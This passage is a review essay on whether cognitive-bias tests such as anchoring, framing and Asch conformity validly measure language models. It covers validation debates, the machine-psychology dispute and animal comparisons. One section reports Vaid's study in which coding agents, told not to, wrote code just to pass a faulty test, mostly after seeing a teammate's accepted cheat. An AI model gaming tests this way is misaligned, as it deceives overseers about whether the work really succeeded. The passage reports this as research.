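where a is the average distance to the other models in its own group and b is the average distance to the models in the other group. The score runs from −1 to 1. It averaged 0.104 when the researchers grouped the models by pretraining, 0.028 when they grouped them by instruction data and 0.014 when they grouped them at random. Only the grouping by pretraining did significantly better than shuffled labels, but 0.104 is still low, so the groups overlap a great deal. When the researchers compared scores on 6,000 individual scenarios instead of 32 averages, the instruction data had a significant effect too, though a smaller one. Six models that other groups had tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral also grouped mainly by pretraining.

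These results support part of claim 3. A model's profile of scores reflects something systematic about the model, which partly persists when the seed and instruction data change. We can't tell which feature of the pretrained model is responsible, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and training text.

The results also do not show that each score measures the bias it is named after. Suppose one pretrained model tends to choose a higher option whenever a prompt contains an extra question. All its tuned versions might inherit this tendency and get high anchoring scores, even if the number in the question made no difference. Their profiles would then be similar for a reason unrelated to anchoring.

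### New versions of a model

Companies also replace their models, often under a similar name. Lin describes a study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's personality scores stayed stable for about four months and across two versions, but adds that stability over time varies between models, tests and traits.

Scores can change a great deal over a longer period. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a 50% chance of nothing. They estimated the sure amount at which each model was indifferent. On their scale, about 9.5 tokens indicates a model that neither avoids nor seeks risk. The figure was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. A buyer who relied on the GPT-4.1 result would have expected too much caution from its successors.

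The newer models' answers also depended less on how the researchers presented the choice. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that these models increasingly just calculate the average payoff, which doesn't change with the wording. If so, their stability comes from arithmetic and may not extend to other decisions. A model can also give very stable answers to one question and still behave differently when the stakes change. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral about risk when the gamble's average payoff was $10, but at $10 million it accepted about 8% less than the average payoff to avoid the risk.

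### Do scores for different biases go together?

In people, scores for different biases correlate only weakly, which is a reason not to add them into one total. There is little evidence on how strongly they correlate in models.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested models for three biases while they searched small collections of documents about fictional people and events. For anchoring, they compared how often a model gave the wrong answer when a document supporting that answer came first in the search results and when it came second. For sunk cost, they tested whether a record of fruitless searching made a model less likely to change its approach than an equally long neutral record did. For confirmation bias, they measured how much accuracy fell when the user suggested a wrong answer.

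MiniMax M2.5 had the largest anchoring effect, 66 percentage points, but no sunk-cost effect. Qwen3-Next had by far the largest sunk-cost effect, 63.5 points. Across the nine models with results for all three biases, the rank correlations were 0.61 between anchoring and confirmation bias, −0.52 between anchoring and sunk cost, and −0.39 between sunk cost and confirmation bias. With nine models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.70 to be statistically significant, so these are too weak to show whether the biases are related, and they don't support adding the three scores together.

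Zhang and Ma also found mixed results. Of their models, only DeepSeek V4-Flash showed a sunk-cost effect in the human direction, but it showed no framing effect. In Bose's experiments, the disagreeable persona that reversed the framing effect also eliminated conformity but only slightly weakened anchoring.

A positive correlation could also reflect model size, since larger models generally gave fewer biased answers in the tests by Knipper and colleagues. Suppose that anchoring and framing scores correlate at 0.50 across a set of models, and that each correlates at −0.70 with size. A standard formula gives the correlation that remains among models of equal size:

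(0.50 − 0.70 × 0.70) / (1 − 0.70²) = 0.02

Removing the effect of model size would eliminate almost all of the relationship between the two bias scores. But if larger models really are less susceptible to both biases, it would also remove a real difference between models.

Kearns proposes a way around this problem for tests of ability. Standard factor analysis ignores a language model's size, while methods based on scaling laws, which predict performance from size, ignore measurement error. In Kearns's "structured capabilities model", size influences abilities, which in turn influence test scores, with some error. On results from a public leaderboard, it fitted better than standard factor analysis after adjustment for complexity, and it predicted results on unseen tests better than the scaling-law method. Kearns did not apply it to bias scores, but researchers could do so with several tests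 of each bias and enough separately pretrained models.

### Looking for four families inside a model

*CogBias* tries to change four families of biases and compares the results: judgement (including anchoring), information processing (such as the effect of the order in which two products appear), social (such as stereotyping) and response (such as choosing the first option). Prompts meant to reduce bias had very different effects on three models. They raised the score for ignoring an option's position by 40.5 points in the response family, and raised accuracy by 5.9 points in the social family. They made little difference to information processing, and lowered accuracy by 4.4 points in the judgement family.

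These results are evidence against treating all the families as one trait. But each family had its own dataset and scoring method, so the prompts may have worked better on some tests for reasons unrelated to the type of bias.

The researchers then examined the activations of two of the models, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. They trained a simple classifier to detect from these numbers whether a prompt encouraged bias. It was right more than 99% of the time, but only because the comparison prompts contained an extra instruction to be objective. The researchers rewrote the prompts so that both kinds gave advice, one recommending a mental shortcut and the other warning against it. Accuracy still averaged 97.8%. This shows that the activations reflect which advice the prompt gave, but a model could represent the advice without having the bias.

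The researchers also ran a stronger test, changing the activations to see whether the answers changed. For each family, they calculated the average difference between activations for the two kinds of prompt and subtracted a multiple of it while the model answered. Biased responses fell by 26% to 30%, depending on the family. A difference taken from another family worked almost as well as one from the same family (a reduction of 0.13 against 0.14, p = 0.61), which suggests that the differences are not specific to families such as social bias or judgement bias. Changes in random directions also reduced bias, and subtracting the calculated differences worked only 1.6% better.

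One possible explanation is that almost any disturbance makes a model respond less to the trigger in the prompt. Changing Qwen's activations to reduce judgement bias also lowered its performance on 25 other benchmarks by an average of 19 percentage points. So although the families respond differently to prompts, the experiments inside the models provide little evidence that the four scores measure separate things.

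### When scores are compared with behaviour

No published study appears to have correlated models' anchoring, framing or conformity scores with how the same models behave in use. The closest correlational evidence is about questionnaires, and it is discouraging.

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They also gave the models everyday tasks: writing reference letters for men and women, recommending neighbourhoods to white and Black users, and advising people on moral dilemmas.

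Scores on the questionnaires correlated with each other as theory predicts. For example, the correlation between sexism and racism scores was 0.47, though with only 17 models this falls just short of statistical significance. But the scores did not predict behaviour. Their correlations with behaviour were weak or negative for morality and negative for sexism and racism, so models with lower sexism or racism scores tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, yet its letters for women often used stereotypical words such as "warm". Within model families, larger models tended to get lower racism scores but show more racial bias in their housing advice.

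Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger safety training that a request for a letter does not. They tested only one task for each construct, so the questionnaires might predict other behaviour better. Still, checking only whether the questionnaires agreed with each other would not have shown that they predicted behaviour on these tasks poorly.

The questionnaires may have failed because psychologists wrote them for people. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, therefore wrote 300 items about things that chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five factors, each with an alpha of at least 0.93. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests and had 151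 people rate a sample of them on the same five factors.

The average correlation between a model's questionnaire score and people's ratings of its behaviour was 0.09. The ratings were imperfect, but reliable enough that a good questionnaire could have reached correlations between 0.55 and 0.78. For guardedness, the quality that people rated most consistently, the correlation was −0.14. The highest correlation was 0.40, for verbosity, but models with high verbosity scores did not clearly write more words. Items written as direct statements and items written as short scenarios ranked the models in unrelated orders, even though they covered the same tendencies.

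Contreras also had language models rate the replies. For responsiveness, or how well a model adapts to and engages with a request, questionnaire scores correlated at 0.53 with these ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. A researcher who used an AI judge to check whether a bias test predicts behaviour could therefore get a misleadingly good result.

Bias tests measure decisions instead of self-descriptions, but Xiao and Yu's results suggest that a model can still decide differently in a test than in actual use. In a second version of their anchoring test, they put all the evidence in the prompt, so the models didn't have to search for it. The order of the evidence then had an effect of 7.5 points on Qwen3-Next and no more than 1 point on any other model. When the models had to search, the effect ranged from 7.6 to 66 points in the nine models with clear results.

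The effect during searching was smaller for Qwen3-Next (34.5 points) than for GPT-5.6 Sol (45.5) or MiniMax M2.5 (66). But someone who had only the version without searching would pick out Qwen3-Next as the model to avoid. The other scores were too close to zero to distinguish the models.

The two versions differ in more than whether the model searches. In Xiao and Yu's published example, the full evidence contains three documents for the right answer and two for the wrong one, while the first page of search results contains one of each. A searching model could also take only three actions, so after one search it could open at most two documents. GLM-5's figure of 7.6 points is low partly because the model declined to choose an answer in 89% of trials. The comparison therefore doesn't show that searching itself makes models more biased, but it does show that a test on a complete set of evidence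 may reveal little about a model that has to find its own.

### Would an Asch score predict copying a cheat?

Cheating in teams of AI agents is a realistic behaviour for bias scores to predict. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests of their code was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions told agents not to write code just to pass that test, and to report any task they could not complete as specified. In some conditions, agents could read a record of their teammates' work. When the record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work.

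This looks like conformity, so scores on an Asch-type test might predict which models copy the cheat. The table shows how often three models cheated in one of the experiments.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 52 points |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 77 points |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 41 points |

The best thing to predict is how much more a model cheats after seeing an example of an accepted cheat, because gpt-5.6-luna often cheated without one. It cheated most often overall, but seeing the example increased gpt-4.1's cheating more. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 attempts when shown such an example.

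For the Asch-type score, a researcher could use unlabelled prompts with invented questions that each model reliably answers correctly on its own, and add Hu and Qu's control, in which the wrong answers have no speaker. The researcher could then test two possible predictors of copying, the total change in the model's answers and the part of that change that depends on the peers. If only the total predicted copying, the cause might be a tendency to follow any text in the prompt.

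The programming task allows the same check. In one of Vaid's experiments, showing the cheat as anonymous code to agents working alone raised the number that cheated from 4 to 12 out of 60, and attributing it to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no further difference. In another, 84 of 84 agents copied a teammate's cheat, and 72 of 84 copied it when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt.

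Peers may explain only part of the behaviour, because the record also shows an agent how to pass the faulty test and suggests that the system permits it. Among agents working alone with nothing to copy, 30 of 68 cheated after reading a sentence explaining that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 agents with an empty record and no such sentence. The researcher would need to check whether the Asch-type score improves a prediction based on simpler facts, such as how often a model cheats alone, how well it writes code and how large it is. The fairest check would be to fit the prediction on some model families and test it on others.

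The study would need many more models than the eight Vaid tested. Suppose the true correlation between conformity and copying is 0.50, and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.80. The expected correlation is then 0.50 × √(0.90 × 0.80), or 0.42. The researcher would need about 42 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting it. With eight models, only a correlation above about 0.71 would be statistically significant.

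Copying may also vary with the task. Vaid cites another experiment from 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Both the models and the tasks differed from Vaid's, so the researcher should first check that several copying tasks rank the same models in a similar order. If they don't, no single score could predict copying on all of the tasks.

A good forecast would also need to account for what the teammates do. In one of Vaid's experiments, 54 of 84 agents cheated after seeing a cheat with no label, but only 18 of 84 did when an honest teammate had also posted a warning. A model that readily follows its peers might copy a cheat in one team and heed the warning in another, so a high conformity score could predict either more cheating or less.

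## The dispute over machine psychology

Supporters of using psychological experiments to study language models call the practice machine psychology. Critics reply that a test written for people reveals nothing about a model's psychology until researchers have revalidated it for models. Both sides agree that many published studies are careless, but disagree about whether better experiments would be enough.

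### The case for psychological experiments

The argument that Hagendorff and colleagues make in *Machine Psychology* has roughly three premises:

1. What matters most about a model is its behaviour at the interface, where people use it.
2. That behaviour is often too complex to predict from what researchers know about the model's internal workings.
3. Psychology has controlled methods for studying systems whose workings are hard to observe.

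They conclude that behavioural experiments are a promising way to understand models.

A critic could use the emphasis on users to argue against the practice, because people don't normally use models under experimental conditions. Questionnaire scores failed to predict how models wrote reference letters, and the order of evidence had a much larger effect once models had to search for the evidence. But researchers discovered both problems by observing behaviour, so the problems are a reason to make experiments more like real use.

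The claim about internal workings may be too pessimistic, since Owusu and colleagues traced most of an anchoring effect to particular connections. However, they needed a behavioural experiment to identify which effect to trace, and the models they studied had at most eight billion parameters. Hagendorff and colleagues point out that behavioural methods work on models of any size, including proprietary ones whose internals outsiders can't inspect. They regard the two kinds of research as complementary.

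The objection to psychology's methods is more serious. Experiments on people rely on many assumptions about how people work, and Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, see no reason to assume that these also hold for models. For example, a psychologist can safely assume that most participants haven't read hundreds of descriptions of the experiment, but a model may have. Controls, however, follow the same logic for models as for people. The researcher asks what else could have produced the result, then removes it. Hu and Qu did this in studying conformity by showing models the same wrong answers without attributing them to any speakers.

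Hagendorff and colleagues also distinguish experiments from self-reports. They accept that a model's answers to a personality questionnaire vary with the prompt, so the answers describe the model only under that prompt. They put more trust in experiments designed so that a model with a certain property would behave differently from one without it. Bias tests are experiments of this kind, so the failures of personality questionnaires don't automatically discredit them.

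Finally, they defend the use of psychological words. A "thin" description of a model covers only its internal states, while a "thick" one also uses terms such as "reasoning" or "intuition" to explain patterns in its behaviour. We explain people's behaviour in mental terms too, even though those terms don't correspond directly to particular sets of brain cells.

A thick description such as "conformity" is useful if it leads to correct predictions, but this one has a poor record. A single ally usually frees a person from a group's influence, so we would expect the same of a model that conforms. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, one ally made almost no difference.

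### The case against human tests

Sühr and colleagues compare testing a model's personality to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the arm has no pulse. If it showed 0, nobody would conclude that the arm was dead. Their argument also has three premises:

1. Psychologists calibrate human tests to a human population.
2. Language models lie outside that population.
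3. Outside the population, a score has its intended meaning only if researchers validate the test again.

They conclude that interpreting a model's score as a human trait without new validation is an "ontological error", a mistake about what kind of thing exists.

To calibrate a personality questionnaire, psychologists write items for a certain group, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and give them to a sample of that group. They then check whether the answers fit the intended traits, and revise the items if not. The resulting scores may mean little outside that group, even for other people. For example, a college admissions test for teenagers would be a bad measure of a small child's ability.

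Most bias tests aren't calibrated against human norms. An anchoring experiment, for example, compares a model's answers with its own answers to a control prompt. Similarly, an engineer could push a person and a robot arm with equal force and measure how far each moves without using human norms. Unlike a pulse, which only the person has, the distance moved is a property of both. The engineer would need a theory of resistance only to claim that both "resisted" the push.

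But the test materials can still be calibrated to people. Jacowitz and Kahneman took their anchors from people's estimates, and Asch's lines were easy for people to compare, but the text version was not easy for the smallest models. The critics' argument therefore undermines any assumption that the same materials put people and models in the same situation, though not the finding that an anchor or a majority moved a model's answers.

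One could also object that models are less alien than a robot arm, because they learned from human writing and people rated many of their replies during training. This is a good reason to look for human traits in models, but it doesn't show that they have them. Sühr and colleagues note that the theory behind a human test may not transfer either, because it summarises the behaviour of creatures with bodies and social lives. The invariance studies give this worry some support, since even models imitating specific people did not fully reproduce the human pattern of answers.

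The argument nevertheless does not establish an "ontological error". We know that a robot arm has no pulse because we know how it works, but nobody understands language models well enough to rule out that they are susceptible to numbers. Sühr and colleagues concede that we can't prove that models lack personality. A claim without validation is unsupported, but it may still be true. They could reply that a monitor displays a number whether or not there is a pulse, so we can't tell from the number alone whether there is one. This justifies asking for new validation without assuming that models lack the trait.

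They also borrow a demand from Paul Meehl, Cronbach's co-author, that researchers put a theory in "grave danger" of failing. Their example is image classification, where researchers tried to explain a neural network's decisions by highlighting the parts of a picture that seemed to matter most. The highlighted pictures looked convincing until researchers produced similar ones from networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. A bias test could include a similar check, using a simple program that chooses a higher option whenever the prompt contains an extra question, ignoring the number in it. If this program gets a human-like anchoring score, the test hasn't put the theory of anchoring in much danger.

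Sühr and colleagues also worry about the social effects of careless interpretation. Reports that a model passed the bar exam may encourage misplaced trust, and a US judge has sanctioned three lawyers for citing fake cases that an AI system generated. Companies might avoid liability by describing their products as if they were people. These risks are plausible, but the lawyers' case is weak evidence because nothing in it suggests that they relied on an exam score.

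### Seven requirements and 25 studies

In *Is Machine Psychology here?*, Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues (2024) examined how often researchers do the validation that critics ask for. They took seven requirements from professional standards for psychological testing and applied them to 25 studies from June 2022 to September 2023, including bias experiments such as Binz and Schulz's work on GPT-3.

| Requirement | What the review found |
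|---|---|
| The test is reliable | Studies checked different kinds of reliability, such as the effect of rewording |
| The test is valid for its intended use | Most studies gave no evidence |
| The format suits the respondent | Most tests did, but no study validated a task that it had converted to text |
| The respondent hasn't seen the test before | Nine studies changed the material, and one showed that the changed test still worked |
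| The test is valid for every model compared | One of the ten studies concerned analysed this thoroughly |
| Translations are valid | Two studies used translations, one of them already validated |
| Other researchers can repeat the procedure | Two studies met this fully, as most others used proprietary models that might disappear |

No study provided evidence that it met all the requirements that applied to it, even though the grading was lenient. For instance, a study could earn the top grade for reliability with one successful check of one kind of reliability. Löhn and colleagues concluded that researchers should not currently compare the test scores of people and models, and should consider defining separate constructs for models.

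The review is old for this field, and 20 of the 25 studies tested GPT-3 or its successors. But two of its requirements still conflict. A published test may be in the model's training data, and a researcher who rewrites it loses the evidence that the test works.

This dilemma is less severe for a bias experiment than for a personality scale. Revalidating a questionnaire can take a large sample and a new factor analysis. To check a new framing story, a researcher can randomly assign a few hundred people to one of its two versions and see whether the usual effect appears. If it does, the rewriting hasn't destroyed the effect in people, which matters when a model shows none, though this doesn't prove that the story works the same way on models.

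### Changing a few words and the whole meaning

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested whether models still answer like people when the wording changes slightly. They took 30 descriptions of good or bad behaviour from earlier studies and greatly changed the meaning of each by altering a few words, sometimes only one letter. They asked 374 people to rate either the original or the changed descriptions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

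GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur rated both sets. Other researchers made Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B further on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. The table gives the average ratings for three descriptions before and after the change.

| Change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to "shame" him becomes to "shave" him | −2.94 to 0.48 | −3.90 to −3.82 |
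| Campaigning to free "wrongfully" convicted prisoners becomes "rightfully" | 2.60 to −1.35 | 3.86 to 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill "stray cats" becomes "rats" | −2.78 to 1.24 | −3.96 to −1.59 |

Each model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original descriptions, but at between 0.46 and 0.64 on the changed ones. People's ratings moved by 2.20 points on average, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.25 for Centaur.

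The high correlations on the original descriptions are very weak evidence for the theory that models simulate human judgement. People rated 16 of the acts as clearly good and 14 as clearly bad, with none in between. The published averages imply that a program could reach a correlation of 0.99 by giving every good act one score and every bad act another.

People's average ratings of the original and changed descriptions correlated at 0.54. A program that repeated the original human ratings and ignored every change would therefore have matched people's ratings of the changed descriptions about as well as GPT-4o-mini did (0.53), and not much worse than Centaur (0.61) or Llama (0.64).

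The evidence against Llama and Centaur is less clear than that against the GPT models. The correlation between their ratings of the two sets did not differ significantly from the human correlation, although a separate comparison of how people's and models' ratings changed showed a difference. The four models are also old, and none is a reasoning model. Schröder and colleagues conclude that psychologists should not use language models in place of participants, but their results don't count against experiments meant to study the models themselves.

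Framing tests seem to lack a control. A framing experiment changes the words but not the facts, so an ideal respondent gives the same answer both times. A model that is insensitive to small changes in wording would do the same. Researchers could distinguish the two by adding pairs of prompts that are worded just as similarly but describe different facts.

| Change in the prompt | Shift in model A's answers | Shift in model B's answers |
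|---|---|---|
| "200 of 600 will be saved" becomes "400 of 600 will die" | 2 points | 2 points |
| "200 of 600 will be saved" becomes "200 of 600 will die" | 3 points | 60 points |

The two models have the same framing score, but only model B has shown that it resists framing. Model A may have failed to detect that the outcome changed.

### Bias experiments on animals

Psychologists have already given bias tests to animals. Marsh and Kacelnik tested 14 starlings for framing by changing how much food the birds expected. A starling could peck one key for four pellets or another for a gamble with equal chances of two or six. On most trials, however, both keys gave the same amount, one pellet in the "gains" treatment and seven in the "losses" treatment. Four pellets should seem like a gain to a bird used to one and a loss to a bird used to seven. In the losses treatment, 12 of the 14 birds preferred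 the gamble. In the gains treatment, eight preferred the certain four pellets, which is close to an even split.

Houston and Wiesner (2020), in *Gains v. losses, or context dependence generated by confusion?*, accept that the treatment changed the birds' choices but doubt that the birds perceived gains and losses. They suggest that a starling sometimes confuses the two kinds of trial and recalls an amount from the wrong kind. In their model, the bird recalls an amount for each key, with an error proportional to the amount, and pecks the key with the larger recalled amount.

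Suppose a bird in the losses treatment wrongly remembers seven pellets. If it remembers seven for the gamble, the gamble easily beats the fixed four. If it remembers seven for the fixed key, that key easily beats the gamble's two but only narrowly beats its six. The mistakes therefore favour the gamble slightly. With a typical error of 20% and a mistaken memory half the time, the model predicts that birds will choose the fixed amount in about 51% of the gains trials and 48% of the losses trials. The birds actually chose it in about 51% and 40%, so confusion predicts the right direction but too small a difference.

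Researchers who study language models have the same kind of dispute. They agree that the effect exists but disagree about what to call it. The name matters because each one implies a different explanation, and the two explanations lead to different predictions. If confusion causes the effect, making the two kinds of trial easier to tell apart should weaken it.

In another version, described in *Endowment effect in capuchin monkeys*, one trader showed a monkey one piece of apple and added a second half the time, while another showed two pieces and took one away half the time. Both gave the same amount on average, but the monkeys preferred the first trader, who seemed to give more than promised. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* also lists framing effects in bonobos, chimpanzees and rats, but calls the method "qualitatively different" because experimenters change animals'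 expectations through experience but frame people's choices in words.

Language models can answer the human version of a test in its original words, which makes the comparison look closer than it is. Starlings can't read about prospect theory, so they can't be repeating the published result. Biologists also have two good explanations for a bias that people and animals share, both given in *Nonhuman gamblers*: the bias emerged early in evolution, or separate species developed it independently through convergent evolution. A language model did not evolve in either way, but it can learn human-like answers from text that people wrote. A match between monkeys and people is therefore better evidence of a shared process than an equally close match between a model and people.

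In research, "conformity" can mean several different behaviours. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* separates three: copying the most common option, abandoning an existing preference to copy it, and copying it more often than its frequency would predict. If 60% of a group chooses option A, an animal showing the third behaviour chooses A more than 60% of the time. Experiments in which all the peers agree can't detect this third behaviour, because no respondent can choose an option more than 100% of the time.

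Individuals can also become alike without copying anyone. In a simulation for *The illusion of conformity*, Dubois (2026) had each member of a group try slightly more or less exploration and keep whatever worked best. Members who differed from the group risked attracting predators. On average, 28% of the groups settled on their original average behaviour, as if the members had conformed. Language models trained on similar text may also agree without being influenced by each other's answers, so a conformity test has to record what each model answers alone.

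One test of normative conformity compares the answers a subject gives in public and in private. *Apes have culture but may not know that they do* reported no good evidence of normative conformity in animals and no known study that had tried this comparison with non-human primates. Bito and colleagues have tried it with language models, although the "public" in their experiment existed only in the prompt.

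Animal researchers also consider carefully what an experiment requires of its subject. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) gives examples such as moving, recognising colours and wanting the reward. *Capuchin monkeys do not show human-like pricing effects* found that the monkeys did not come to prefer more expensive food. This null result was informative because the monkeys had shown that they understood the prices. A sunk-cost test for language models could similarly check that the model has registered how much money has already been spent.

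### When a test hides a competence

In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) warn that a test written for one species can make another look less capable than it is. Dogs, for example, once seemed unable to keep track of a hidden object that moved. In the usual test, an experimenter hid a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen and left the reward there. Dogs searched badly, but later research suggested that the container had distracted them, and they did better on other tests. The paper also describes the opposite case of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its owner's unconscious cues.

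Psychologists describe both mistakes using Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence (the underlying ability) and performance (what someone does on a particular occasion). A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a nervous student may perform badly despite having it. Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines in 2020. According to *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, he argued that differences in how researchers give a task to people and machines can hide what either can do.

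Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers apply this distinction unfairly, because they often question a model's successes but rarely its failures. They call one form of this anthropocentric bias "auxiliary oversight", which means blaming a failure on a lack of competence when something else about the task caused it. For example, researchers can ask a model which of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" is better English, or compare the probabilities it gives the two sentences. Models often show more grammatical skill with the second method, because they don't have to answer a question about grammar.

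Unequal preparation can make language models look worse than people. In one study, people beat language models at matching subjects to verbs in complicated sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a prompt with a few examples, they did as well as people or better.

The ability relevant to a bias test is disregarding irrelevant information, and the test's format can hide that ability. For example, Qwen3-8B followed random numbers much less when Jhang asked for five estimates instead of one. Its score for single estimates would therefore be poor evidence that the model can't disregard an anchor.

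Researchers may also hold models to a standard that people don't meet. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses this tendency, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". For example, a model whose estimate shifts slightly towards a random number looks defective compared with a perfectly rational respondent, but people's estimates shift too. A fair comparison would give people the same questions under the same conditions.

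The other bias Millière and Rathkopf describe is "mechanistic chauvinism", denying that a model has a competence because it succeeds in a different way from people. They argue that an unusual method of adding still counts as addition if it works for new numbers, but looking up memorised sums does not. By this reasoning, a model that avoids framing effects by calculating payoffs really avoids them, at least wherever the calculation works.

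This defence works for claims about competence, such as the claim that a model is good at ignoring frames, because the method people use is irrelevant to them. But a claim that a model has the same bias as people may be about the process that produces the bias. Asking whether the process is similar is then part of testing the claim, and is not chauvinistic. Millière and Rathkopf recommend starting with human categories as a guide to what to look for, and revising them as researchers learn how models work.

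### Three remedies

| Remedy | What it offers | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Validate human tests again for models | A comparison with people, if the validation succeeds | Speed, and any tendency that people lack |
| Build tests for models from the start | Constructs that suit models | Direct comparison with people and decades of earlier research |
| Keep the experiments but drop the human names | Controlled evidence of what changes a model's answers | The predictions and explanations attached to the human terms |

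Revalidating human tests on models is the natural choice for comparing models with people. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) proposes doing this by checking whether models' answers agree with related measures, differ from unrelated ones and predict other results. It also counts a test as externally valid if models' answers lead to the same psychological theory as people's do. This last requirement combines two questions, whether the test measures a stable tendency in models and whether that tendency is organised as it is in people. A test could measure the tendency very well and still fail the requirement because the tendency is organised differently in people.

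Validation is also slow, and a new generation of models may require more of it. It can defeat the purpose for researchers who want models to replace participants. Schröder and colleagues cite an argument that if every simulated study needs human data to check it, researchers could just use the human data.

Sühr and colleagues prefer tests designed for models from the start. Some human traits may mean nothing in a model, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) predicts that researchers will find cognitive processes in AI systems that people do not have. Researchers can also do things with models that they can't do with people, such as controlling what a model learns before the test. But nobody yet knows which constructs to measure or which models a sample should represent, and the population of models changes quickly. A new test also needs as much validation as an old one. Contreras wrote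 a questionnaire specifically for chatbots, but its scores hardly predicted how people rated the chatbots' behaviour.

The remaining option keeps the control and treatment prompts but reports only how the answers differ between them. A researcher would report that "answers rose by 7.5 points after a question that mentioned 74%", and could call this a number-mention effect. *Machine Psychometrics*, by Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), whose company works on AI, comes close to this approach. It keeps batteries of bias tests as one source of evidence about tendencies such as "suggestibility resistance", without claiming that models have human minds. But "suggestibility" is also a psychological term, so using it in place of another still requires evidence.

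Dropping the names makes useful experiments harder to think of and earlier studies harder to find. "Anchoring" leads a researcher to ask whether knowledge, warnings and reasons against the number weaken the effect, questions that "number-mention effect" does not suggest. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by using the human theory to choose their experiments and a neutral description to report the results.

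This seems the best place to start for most bias tests, because it requires the fewest assumptions and leaves the other two options open. Researchers can adopt the human name later if they find that the effect responds to the same conditions in models and people. Withdrawing a name is harder once developers, journalists and other researchers have begun to use it.
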